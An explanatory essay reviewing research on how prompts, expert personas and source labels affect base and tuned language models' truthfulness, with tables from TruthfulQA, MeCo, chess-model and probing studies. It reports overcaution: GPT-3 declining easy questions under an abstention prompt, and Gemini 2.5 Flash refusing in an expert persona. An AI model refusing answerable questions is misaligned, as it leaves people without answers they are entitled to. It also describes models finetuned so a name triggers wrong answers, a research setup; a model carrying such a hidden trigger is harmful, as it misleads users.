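Lin and colleagues first tested candidate questions on GPT-3 with the default prompt and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The filtering puts the default prompt at a disadvantage, because it kept some questions that GPT-3 got wrong only by chance with that wording and might get right with another. Prompt searches have the opposite problem, because chance inflates the winning prompt's score.

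They also published average truth scores for the unfiltered questions alone. These scores allow partial credit. For example, a mostly true answer gets 0.9, and a mixture of true and false gets 0.1.

| Prompt | All 817 questions | 380 unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answer | 0.209 | 0.284 |
| Bare question | 0.275 | 0.315 |
| Chat | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Blog post | 0.351 | 0.380 |
| Professor Smith | 0.586 | 0.595 |
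| Conspiracy theorist | 0.125 | 0.157 |

The professor's score was 2.8 times the default's on all questions and 2.1 times on the unfiltered ones. The bare question's lead over the default fell by about half, so the full scores are weak evidence that solved examples make GPT-3 much less truthful. The blog post's lead fell by about a third. The conspiracy prompt scored 40% below the default on all questions and 45% below it on the unfiltered ones. Filtering therefore explains part of the professor's lead but none of the conspiracy prompt's deficit. These scores measure only truthfulness, so they don't show how much of the professor's remaining lead came from declining to answer.

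The models that Lin and colleagues tested in their main experiments are also old. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the others were out by 2021. The pattern of larger models being less truthful didn't hold for every later base model. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the largest version of Gopher did better than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues note that DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training data more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. A model with less exposure to myths might benefit less from an expert framing.

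A limited search found no repeat of the six-prompt comparison on a newer base model. A repeat should use new questions, since the originals have been public since 2021 and have probably entered later training data. It would also help to test the three parts of the professor prompt (the professor, the request for care and the abstention rule) separately, using eight prompts to cover every combination. If the professor raised the number of correct, informative answers even without the abstention rule, that would be evidence that attributing answers to an expert can make them more accurate.

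### Prompts that let GPT-3 reject a question

Some earlier experiments gave GPT-3 a way to reject questions that make no sense. In 2020, Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3 answered such questions as if they made sense, saying that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that GPT-3 was only continuing the text as the AI in it might, and that the prompt should specify what this AI can do. He added an introduction about a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then rejected the question about bonks.

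*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a blog post, tested this idea using a prompt with more examples of both kinds. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected had answers it could not have known, such as Larry Page's email password.

This tally slightly overstates how well GPT-3 did. GPT-3 at first rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works. The author noticed that both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and counted the question as a success when GPT-3 then answered it. The tally also leaves out eight sensible questions worded like the nonsense examples, of which GPT-3 rejected six. One of the six was about where people learn to play the piano, which GPT-3 apparently rejected because one of the examples was about where rocks learn to play it.

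Before changing the examples, the author had also typed the first letter of an answer to the hard-drive question, which kept GPT-3 from rejecting the question. GPT-3 continued with a correct sentence about storing data with a magnetic field. The original prompt had therefore kept GPT-3 from giving an answer it could produce, even though the prompt described the AI as "brilliant". The prompt also didn't make GPT-3 more reliable on the questions it did answer. For example, GPT-3 treated "Can I walk to mars?" as a sensible question and answered yes.

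Davis (2022), a critic who had worked with Gary Marcus on questions for AI Dungeon, suspected that GPT-3 was rejecting unusual questions rather than meaningless ones. He pointed out that "yo be real" is also a natural reply to a question nobody could be expected to answer. His own prompt therefore offered three options, with an example of each: the answer, "I don't know", or "yo be real" for pure nonsense.

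GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to a few meaningful questions, such as whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It replied "I don't know" to many easy ones, including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Of the seven questions it did answer, it got five right.

Davis also ran some of the questions with a simpler prompt that had no "I don't know" option. Where GPT-3 had previously said that it didn't know, it now gave a wrong answer. In those cases, the option to abstain had replaced mistakes rather than right answers, as a cautious framing should. The test had only about 25 questions, and Davis didn't state which version of GPT-3 he used. OpenAI had already developed tuned versions by then, so his results may not apply to the base model.

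Both tests show that a prompt can get GPT-3 to abstain, but that GPT-3 is poor at choosing when. Its choice appears to depend partly on how closely a question resembles the examples or how ordinary it sounds. A user who adds an abstention rule to a prompt should therefore check how many easy questions the model now declines to answer.

### Expert personas on tuned models

The large recent studies of expert personas are only indirect evidence about base models because they use tuned models, which tend to keep one voice whatever the context. However, they are better than TruthfulQA for distinguishing accuracy from caution, because their main tests are multiple choice and a model can't improve its score on such a test by abstaining.

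Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Google for *Playing Pretend*, a study from the Wharton business school. They asked 198 graduate-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, repeating each question 25 times under each prompt. Some prompts described the model as a world-class expert in a subject, and others as a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

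On the science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On the other set, five of the six models did not improve significantly with any expert persona. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained 8.9 points with an engineering expert persona. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain, so Basil and colleagues regard the result as a quirk of one model. They ran every test, including the baseline without a persona, with a general instruction that called the model "a very intelligent assistant". This may have left less for the expert personas to add.

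Personas with little knowledge often lowered accuracy. The toddler persona did so in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication. But the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the science questions by 9.8 points. Overall, the results resemble those for GPT-3, where expert personas helped little and ignorant ones did some harm.

Gemini 2.5 Flash became more cautious when given the persona of an expert in an unrelated subject. It declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. A real economist might also decline a physics question, but a refusal doesn't help someone who wants the answer.

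Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas can lower accuracy even when the persona is favourable. They tested six models, some tuned to follow instructions and others trained on the reasoning of a stronger model, and used "base model" to mean a tuned model without a persona. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest.

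The personas did improve scores for writing and for extracting information from a text, tasks where style mattered and a language model judged the answers. On one test, a safety monitor persona raised the share of harmful requests that the models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. As with Professor Smith, describing the speaker had a large effect on what the model would say.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts a tuned model into a mode of following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts. In support, they found larger losses on MMLU in models trained more heavily to follow persona descriptions. If they are right, a base model shouldn't lose accuracy in the same way, because it has had no separate training to follow personas. The drop on MMLU is therefore a reason to leave expert descriptions out of factual prompts for tuned models, but it is weak evidence about whether a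 base model would answer better as an expert.

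## Whether labelling the source of training text lets a prompt call on reliable sources

A prompt that introduces the speaker as a professor is weak evidence that expert text will follow, because anyone can write such an introduction. Developers can give a model better evidence by labelling each training document with its source, usually its web address. The model can then learn what text from each site is like, and a user can put a reliable site's address before a question in the hope of getting the answer that site would give.

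*Steerable by Design* (2026), which introduces a way to train models that are easier to steer, explains the idea with a training set drawn only from Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary base model has to infer the source $f$ from the context $c$, so the mixture formula applies with sources in place of authors. $P(f \mid c)$ is the probability of a source given the context, and $P(a \mid c, f)$ is the probability of an answer given the context and that source. A few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt can make Reddit more probable and so change the answer. A model that receives the source as a separate input predicts $P(a \mid c, f)$ directly, so the prompt's style no longer determines which source it imitates.

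An address at the top of a prompt has a similar effect only if the model has learned to rely on it. On the ordinary web, an encyclopedia's address may come before an encyclopedia article or before a forum post that links to one. Suppose that the article follows 40% of the time, that the encyclopedia gives the true answer 90% of the time, and that the forum gives it 30% of the time. A model trained on ordinary web text would then give the true answer 54% of the time. A model whose training labels were always correct could treat the address as a certain sign of an encyclopedia article and reach 90%.

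### What labels change during training

Labels may also affect which facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and estimated how much of the information the weights held. When each fact came up 100 times in training, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Adding seven junk tokens for every useful one cut this by a factor of 20, to about 0.05 bits, even though each fact still came up 100 times. When they also put a special token before all the useful text, the models stored about 0.5 bits per parameter, half as much as without the junk.

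Allen-Zhu and Li compare the special token to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, but their experiment didn't use real addresses. Junk text also had much less effect on common facts. Even without the token, it reduced storage by a factor of only 1.3 when the model saw each fact 1,000 times. Labels should therefore matter most for rare facts, and no prompt can recover a fact the model didn't store.

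Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied whether a model learns more from a source that has proved reliable. They took Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, and trained it further in two stages:

1. The model saw statements that gave famous people made-up aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings. Statements with one string always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other always contradicted them.
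2. The model saw new aliases with the same two strings, but no questions or answers about them.

When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those introduced with the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. But when they asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did even better on aliases introduced with a string it had never seen before. The researchers could not explain this result. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable string more than to rely on the reliable one.

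The researchers suggest that models might similarly learn to absorb more from Wikipedia than from 4chan, an anonymous message board. If so, reliable sources already have somewhat more influence on the weights, which leaves less for a prompt to correct. The researchers also found the effect in models trained from scratch, but they used artificial tags rather than the names of real sources.

### Training on real web addresses

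In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried labels on real web pages. In their method, MeCo, each document begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" for the first 90% of training. The model learns to predict the document but not the address. The documents have no addresses during the last 10%, called the cooldown, so that the model also works without them.

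Their main model has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens. With five examples in the prompt and no address, it averaged 56.7% on ten tests, mostly of science and common sense. An ordinary base model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of training on the same data, and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Without the cooldown, a model that saw addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3% when the prompt had none.

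Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the effect of chance, they repeated the last 10% of the ordinary model's training with different data and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points. This probably understates the uncertainty, because all the repeats shared the first 90% of training.

Replacing each address with its own random string gave the same average of 56.7%. For training, then, it seems to be enough that the label shows which documents come from the same source. But to prompt for a reliable source, a user has to know which label stands for one. Training on random strings would also give a model no basis for associating a new address containing the word "fact" with accurate text.

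### Adding an address to the question

Gao and colleagues made up a suitable web address for each test, such as factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They did not try several addresses and keep the best, so selection did not inflate the scores. They gave the same addresses to both models, again with five examples in the prompt.

| Model | No address | Invented address | Change |
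|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 55.7% | 55.8% | +0.1 |
| MeCo model | 56.7% | 57.2% | +0.5 |

Even the MeCo model's gain could be due to chance. The tests contained about 10,000 questions in all. If the address changed whether the answer was right on one question in ten, the gain would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

The results on individual tests also give little sign that the MeCo model used the addresses to recall more facts. On OpenBookQA, adding factquizmaster.com raised the MeCo model's score by 0.4 points and the ordinary model's by 0.2. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, quizsmart.com raised the MeCo model's score by 1.4 points and the ordinary model's by 1.3. On TruthfulQA, factcheckfun.com helped the ordinary model slightly more, raising its score by 1.9 points compared with 1.6 for the MeCo model. Judging by the averages, most of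 the MeCo model's advantage came from three other tests, which cover physical common sense, social common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to.

A separate experiment with real addresses and no examples produced much larger differences. It compared 4chan with factmonster.com, a trivia site.

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
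| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The trivia site beat 4chan by 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA, but all the figures in this table are for the MeCo model. Gao and colleagues give no such results for the ordinary model, so the 7.3 points are not evidence that naming a good site helps a model trained without labels. The comparison with 4chan also makes the benefit look larger than it is, since factmonster.com beat the prompt without an address by 6.2 points. (The paper's introduction credits a gain of about 6 points to the invented factquizmaster.com, but the results table shows it for factmonster.com.)

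The 6.2 points need not come from the site's reliability either. The address of a trivia site suggests that a quiz follows, which makes the task clearer. Five examples without any address raised the MeCo model's score on CommonsenseQA from 54.7% to 63.8%, more than factmonster.com did alone. Once the prompt had five examples, adding an address raised the score by only 1.4 points. This is consistent with the address and the examples helping in much the same way, though the two comparisons used different addresses.

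Comparing a quiz site full of mistakes with a reliable site that has no quizzes would separate the two explanations. If reliability matters more, the site without quizzes should score higher.

### Naming a reputable source to an ordinary base model

The ordinary model's gain of 0.1 points gives little reason to expect that naming a reputable site in the prompt will make such a model more accurate. But the test conditions were unfavourable, because the addresses were invented, the model was small and the five examples had already made the task clear. Most of the questions also lacked a popular wrong answer, and the author view predicts the largest effects on questions that have one. A better test would put a well-known encyclopedia's address before questions about common misconceptions, without examples.

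An address can change what an ordinary model writes even if it doesn't improve the answers. Gao and colleagues had both models write 4,096 short texts and used a classifier to rate their offensiveness. Starting with Wikipedia's address made both models' texts less offensive, though the effect was stronger with MeCo. The ordinary model had evidently learned some link between the address and a style of writing. Gao and colleagues also cite work by Weller and colleagues, which found that models quote more from their training data when prompts include phrases such as "according to Wikipedia". This is useful for checking an answer but doesn't make it correct.

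Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, separated the effect of training with source labels from the effect of prompting with them. They trained models on news articles that were either labelled with their web address, country and continent or left unlabelled. They then asked both kinds of model questions whose answers differ between countries, such as which agency publishes census figures, and put a country and continent before each question. A pair of prompts counted as a success if changing the label moved the ranking of the two answers in the right direction for both countries.

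| Size of model | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Without a label in the prompt, the two prompts were identical, so the success rate was zero by design. Most of the effect came from putting the label in the prompt, and training with labels added only 2.8 points at the larger size. An ordinary base model can therefore use a label it was not trained on. However, a country's name supplies information that the question lacks, as adding "in Australia" would. A reputable source's name doesn't change what the question means, so this result is better evidence for making questions specific than for naming reliable sources.

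Some developers now use source labels when training large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model that uses 11 billion parameters per token, describes starting each training text with a readable label that gives the text's type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. The developers added the labels to make training more efficient, but someone prompting the base version of such a model might do better to copy the label format than to describe an expert in a sentence.

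### Why labels can fail with short prompts

Later experiments suggest that training with web addresses helps less when the prompt is short. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They put the full address before 90% of the text and mixed in the other 10%, unlabelled, throughout training. They tested the models on nine tasks, with no address in the prompt.

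| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Trained with addresses | 46.9% | 47.8% |

Adding an address that matched the task raised the five-example score from 47.8% to 48.3%, the same half-point gain as in Gao and colleagues' test. However, Fan and colleagues did not reproduce MeCo's advantage. Their own MeCo model scored 46.7% with five examples, no better than the ordinary model. They suggest that differences in the data, models or test software may be responsible.

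*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible reason why short prompts are a problem. The researchers generated artificial sentences from 32 possible grammars, each made by choosing one of two sets of rules at each of five levels. Half of the training sentences had labels identifying the rules at some or all levels, and the other half had blank labels. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled sentence and measured how often it completed the sentence grammatically.

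| Levels labelled in training | First 5 tokens given | First 10 tokens | First 25 tokens | First 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given only five tokens, the models trained with three or five levels of labels almost always failed. Once it had ten tokens, the three-level model did better than the model trained without labels. To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from each model's internal states. After five tokens, the classifiers were about as accurate as guessing on the models trained with three or five levels of labels, but much more accurate on the model trained without labels. The gap had largely disappeared after 50 tokens.

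Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a similar mixture formula. Labels make it easier to learn what each source would write, $P(a \mid c, f)$. But a model that often receives the source as a label is trained less on inferring it from the text, so its estimate of $P(f \mid c)$ is worse when the text is short. Examples lengthen the prompt, so the model has more text from which to infer the source. This fits the results of Fan and colleagues.

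The same explanation could account for part of factmonster.com's large effect in a prompt without examples. The MeCo model may have been poor at inferring the source from a bare question, and so benefited from being given the address. Some of the 6.2 points would then offset a weakness that the training method caused, and an ordinary base model would have less to gain. However, real questions are less ambiguous than five tokens of an artificial grammar, and in prompts without examples, Fan and colleagues' address-trained model did no worse than the ordinary one.

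### Labelling quality instead of the source

A label could also state directly how good a document is. Fan and colleagues tried this with scores for educational value, rounded to whole numbers. With five examples in the prompt, the resulting model averaged 46.6%, slightly less than the ordinary model's 46.7%. Adding "Quality Score: 5" to the prompt, to ask for the best text, raised the average to 47.0%. On CommonsenseQA, training with the labels lowered the score from 45.1% to 41.0%, and adding the quality score to the prompt raised it only to 44.3%.

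More detailed scores worked better in training. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used two-digit scores, so a document that scored 3.4 was labelled 34. The model trained with these labels averaged 47.3% with no label in the prompt, compared with 47.7% for one trained with full URLs. Using both labels brought no further gain.

The model probably did not gain mainly by learning which sources to trust. Labelling each document with a detailed description of its topic and format also gave 47.3%, and adding the same five new tokens to every document gave 47.1%. Identical tokens contain no information about quality, so they must have helped in some other way. The researchers found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the text, so it may have learned to detect quality without being given labels.

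The training set also limited the effect a quality label could have in a prompt. It contained only documents with rounded scores of 3 to 5 out of 5, so asking for the highest score could steer the model from good text to slightly better text, but not away from the worst text on the web. A stronger test would be to train a model on both poor and excellent documents with detailed scores, then ask it about common misconceptions with a high score, a low score and no score in the prompt.

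## Whether a less-informed author makes a model underreport what it knows

The author view implies that a base model can hold a fact and still fail to state it because the prompt seems to be written by someone who wouldn't know it. Testing this claim requires two prompts that contain the same questions in the same format and differ only in how much their authors seem to know. If the claim is true, the model will answer fewer questions correctly when the author seems less informed.

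Some earlier results fit the claim. GPT-3 did worse after reading a conspiracy theorist's answers, several tuned models did worse when playing a toddler, and a model trained with web addresses did slightly worse after 4chan's address. But these prompts also changed the topic, the instructions or the kind of document, so they don't isolate the effect of the author's knowledge.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

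Suppose a base model continues "idk much science but we have seasons because" with a remark about the distance to the Sun. It may never have learned that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. It may have misread the task, perhaps by taking the line as the start of a joke. Or it may know the right answer and understand the task, but predict what somebody who writes like this would say. Misreading the task can also make a model underreport what it knows, but a clearer format would fix that without making the author sound better informed.

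An experimenter can tell these causes apart by changing the prompt, drawing many samples, or reading the model's internal states.

| Test | The model lacks the fact | The model misreads the task | The model predicts an uninformed author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add signs of competence, keep the format | Still wrong | Still wrong | More often right |
| Make the format clearer, keep the signs of ignorance | Still wrong | More often right | Still wrong |
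| Draw many samples | The right answer is no more common than guessing would make it | Many samples don't answer the question | Most samples answer the question, often with a popular mistake |
| Read the internal states | No trace of the right answer | A trace is possible | A trace is likely |

Each test has a weakness. A model that has learned only the popular mistake will repeat it in sample after sample, just as it would if it were imitating a less-informed author, so the samples should be compared with those from a better prompt. A classifier trained on internal states may recognise a right answer that the model could never produce, as Gekhman and colleagues' classifier did for some questions. A matched pair of prompts is hard to write. For example, misspelling "Lake Victoria" suggests a careless author but also makes the lake harder to identify, so both prompts should spell the name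 correctly.

### The person who asks and the person who answers

A question and its answer often have different authors. On a forum, a teenager may ask why the sky is blue and a physicist may reply. A base model trained on many such exchanges should not predict an ignorant answer merely because the question shows ignorance. In revision notes or a completed quiz, however, one person may have written everything, so the spelling of the question is direct evidence about whoever answers it.

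Even when different people write the question and the answer, a careless question can be evidence about the answerer because it suggests where the exchange took place. Suppose that 90% of answers on a moderated reference site are true, compared with 50% on a casual forum. If a carefully written question has a 70% chance of coming from the reference site and otherwise comes from the forum, its answer has a 78% chance of being true (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). If a careless question has only a 20% chance of coming from the reference site, its answer has a 58% chance of being true.

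This argument follows from the mixture formula, and its numbers are invented. The effect could reverse in texts where experts answer beginners, such as a science column for children. A prompt writer could therefore keep a carelessly written question from making the answer worse by adding evidence about the answerer, for example by placing the question in an interview with a specialist.

### Mistakes in the prompt

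The best-known evidence that a flawed prompt lowers the quality of a model's output comes from code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT models further on public code. Codex was still trained only to predict the next token, so it resembles a base model that specialises in programs. The researchers gave it prompts containing either good code or code with subtle bugs, then measured how often the code it wrote worked.

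Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the good ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The author view can explain this, because a programmer who makes mistakes could also write a comment asking for correct code. Codex also did worse with no examples than with good ones. One possible reason is that, without examples, it predicts a mixture of good and bad programmers, but the good examples may also have made the task clearer.

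Chen and colleagues infer from the results after good examples that Codex was capable of writing better code. They count a model as capable of a task if prompting, a little further training or a change to its internals can get it to do the task using abilities it already has. This closely matches the idea of underreporting. They also consider whether the buggy prompts were so strange that Codex could no longer write good code after them, but think this unlikely to matter much because they chose bugs that are common in public code, such as loops that run once too often and single-character typos.

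*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, reports that larger models wrote more correct code than smaller ones even after buggy prompts. Size helped even more after good prompts, so the gap in correctness between good and buggy prompts grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* attributes this gap to unwanted imitation, since buggy code in the training data tends to precede more buggy code.

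A model can fail after a bug for reasons other than imitation. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four other code models on half-written programs. The models solved between 41.1% and 54.9% of problems at the first attempt when the half-written part had no potential bug, but only between 0.5% and 3.1% when it had one. They had to continue the flawed program, so an ending that suited the original beginning could now give the wrong result.

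The common completions often stayed the same with or without the bug. A model that had inferred that the code's author was a worse programmer should have changed its predictions, so in these cases the models seem to have overlooked the bug. In other cases, the predictions changed a lot but the models still failed to work around the bug. The huge drop is therefore poor evidence for author imitation. The Codex result is better evidence because it comes from comparing good and bad examples.

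Codex is close to an untuned model, but writing a program differs from recalling a fact. Small mistakes in many places can break a program, and a programmer's carelessness in one function is good evidence of carelessness in the next. A writer's spelling mistakes are weaker evidence that the writer doesn't know a fact, such as the capital of Australia.

### Right answers in the middle layers

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the model's internal state. If a model first works out the right answer and then changes it to suit the prompt, the right answer should be easier to find in the middle layers than in the last one.

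Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for this in 11 models, eight of them untuned. They used 14 classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and put up to 40 solved examples in the prompt. In one condition, they swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive sentence in the examples had the label "negative". They then took the internal state after each layer before the last and turned it into token probabilities, using the model's own last step.

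Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the labels were right or wrong. It then diverged at about the same layer on almost every task, rising with right labels and falling with wrong ones. In GPT-J, an untuned model with 6 billion parameters, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two tasks. The table shows how much accuracy three untuned models regained when the researchers disabled the later layers. The last column shows this gain as a share of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

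| Model | Right labels | Swapped labels | Swapped labels, late layers disabled | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% | 22% |
| GPT-J | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% | 37% |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% | 5% |

GPT-J's gain of 10.3 points is far larger than the standard error of about 1.5 points on each score, but GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 points could easily be chance. Even in GPT-J, the gain made up less than half of the lost accuracy. So the middle layers favoured the right answer more than the final output did, but they didn't contain all the right answers, with later layers then replacing them.

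Halawi and colleagues traced much of the harm to a few attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier text. These heads copied wrong labels from similar examples. Removing five of them closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between accuracy after right labels and accuracy after wrong ones, and hardly changed accuracy after right labels. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) left the heads in place and let the model stop at an intermediate layer. On most of its datasets, this also gave better answers than the full model when the examples were harmful.

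Swapped labels are an imperfect stand-in for an ignorant author because they follow a rule. A model that learns to call positive sentences "negative" may have understood the task as the examples define it. Random and half-right labels follow no such rule, but with 40 examples they still lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 and 12 points respectively, compared with 28 for swapped labels. Min and colleagues had found that random labels usually did little harm, but they also saw a large effect on GPT-J.

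These drops are easier to explain as imitation of an unreliable author, and disabling late layers helped with these labels too. However, a model can copy a label from the prompt without inferring anything about its author. Factual questions usually come without such labels, so copying may play little part in recall.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters so that a name alone would trigger wrong answers. They made a separate version of each model for each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it named Bob. For example, Bob accepts the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit is one too high.

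The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal states from Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one. The best kind of classifier closed 89% of the gap between the scores expected for untruthful and truthful prompts. It closed 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Classifiers worked more reliably on the middle layers than on later ones, as one would expect if the model adjusts its answer to the speaker late in the process.

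So a model's internal states can track the truth while its output is wrong. But Mallen and colleagues had trained the models to make Bob's mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary base model would infer ignorance from someone's writing style. The recovery was also weaker on factual subjects. On hard science questions, the best method closed 40% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts. On questions about capitals and authors, there was almost no gap to close, so the method's score there means little.

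### A model that estimates a player's skill

Two chess-playing models had to infer players' skill without labels or instructions. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained these small transformers on 16 million games people had played online. Each game was a string of moves without the players' ratings, and the models learned only to predict the next character.

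Karvonen then trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal state whether a player had a low or a high rating, leaving out the many players in between. It was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model, which has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. A classifier trained on the same network with random weights reached 69.3%, so some of the signal was available without learning about chess. The trained model's higher accuracy suggests that it had learned to estimate skill because this helps it predict the next move.

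To see whether the estimate affected play, he averaged the model's internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the internal state should make the model play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should do the opposite. He tested this in 5,000 games per condition against Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest setting. Some games began normally and others with 20 random moves.

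| Model and opening | No change | Towards strong players | Towards weak players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal opening | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal opening | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After random moves, the larger model won 16.7% of its games, and steering it towards strong players raised this to 43.2%. The same steering added only 2.7 percentage points after a normal opening. Karvonen suggests that the random moves may have led the model to predict weak players' moves, so that it played worse than it could. If so, text that looked like poor work made an untuned model underreport what it knew.

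Random moves also produce positions that rarely occur in real games, and a model may play these badly because it saw few of them in training. This could account for the half of the drop that the steering didn't reverse. A better test would compare the model's play after real moves by weak players with its play after real moves by strong players that led to equally good positions.

Chess is also a favourable case for the claim. Every move is evidence of the player's skill, and a weak player's next move is likely to be weak too. A base model that reads one badly spelled sentence has much less evidence of what the author knows, and spelling may have little to do with whether the author knows the fact in question. Like Andreas, Karvonen steered the model through its internal state rather than with a prompt.

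### Why ignorance is hard to imitate

A model can underreport in this way only if it can predict how someone who doesn't know the fact would answer. Kang and colleagues doubt that current models do this well. They describe a level of knowledge that fits a person's age and education as one of the hardest human traits to reproduce, and report that both base and tuned models have trouble making themselves "unknow" what they know. Models also have difficulty attempting a problem by a wrong method that a real person might use.

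Kang and colleagues think base models can underreport what they know when imitating a less-informed author. They report that base models reproduce many false beliefs and faulty methods typical of people, but usually less often than people do. The main text gives no error rates, so the size of the difference is unclear. They are exploring the use of a second model to estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know something, so that the base model would use that information only that often.

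*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) measured a related failure. In one of the 480 scenes, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The model playing the character is given the Spanish sentence and can translate it, but the character should not be able to answer.

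Zhang paired each scene with a twin that had a different object and place, then counted how often replies mentioned the twin's fact in order to subtract lucky guesses. In 11 openly released models, characters used the hidden fact 66.7 percentage points more often than guessing would explain when they didn't know the language, and 72.2 points more often when they couldn't hear the speech. Ten of the 11 models correctly stated in at least 87% of scenes that the character did not understand. Recognising this was evidently not enough for most models to write as that character, since the hidden fact still appeared 68.4 points more often than guessing would explain in scenes where the model got this right.

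The size of the leak depends on the model and can depend heavily on the prompt's format. Five of six proprietary models leaked by 9 points or less in the main tests. For one openly released model, changing only the layout of the scene's data raised the leak for unheard speech from 0 to 62 points.

Zhang's results provide little evidence about recall in a base model, because the hidden fact was in the prompt, where copying is easy, and the test relied on chat-style instructions. Zhang suggests that the models may be following fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes what the characters failed to notice. If so, a model that leaks the fact may still be imitating a text, one whose narrator knows everything.

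### How a model can leak and underreport at once

A model can both leak knowledge and underreport it on the same set of questions. In the earlier example, informed authors answer correctly 90% of the time and uninformed authors 30%. Suppose the model can't fully set aside what it knows, so the uninformed authors it simulates answer correctly 60% of the time.

| Probability that the author is informed | Real authors | Model that leaks |
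|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 84% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 63% |

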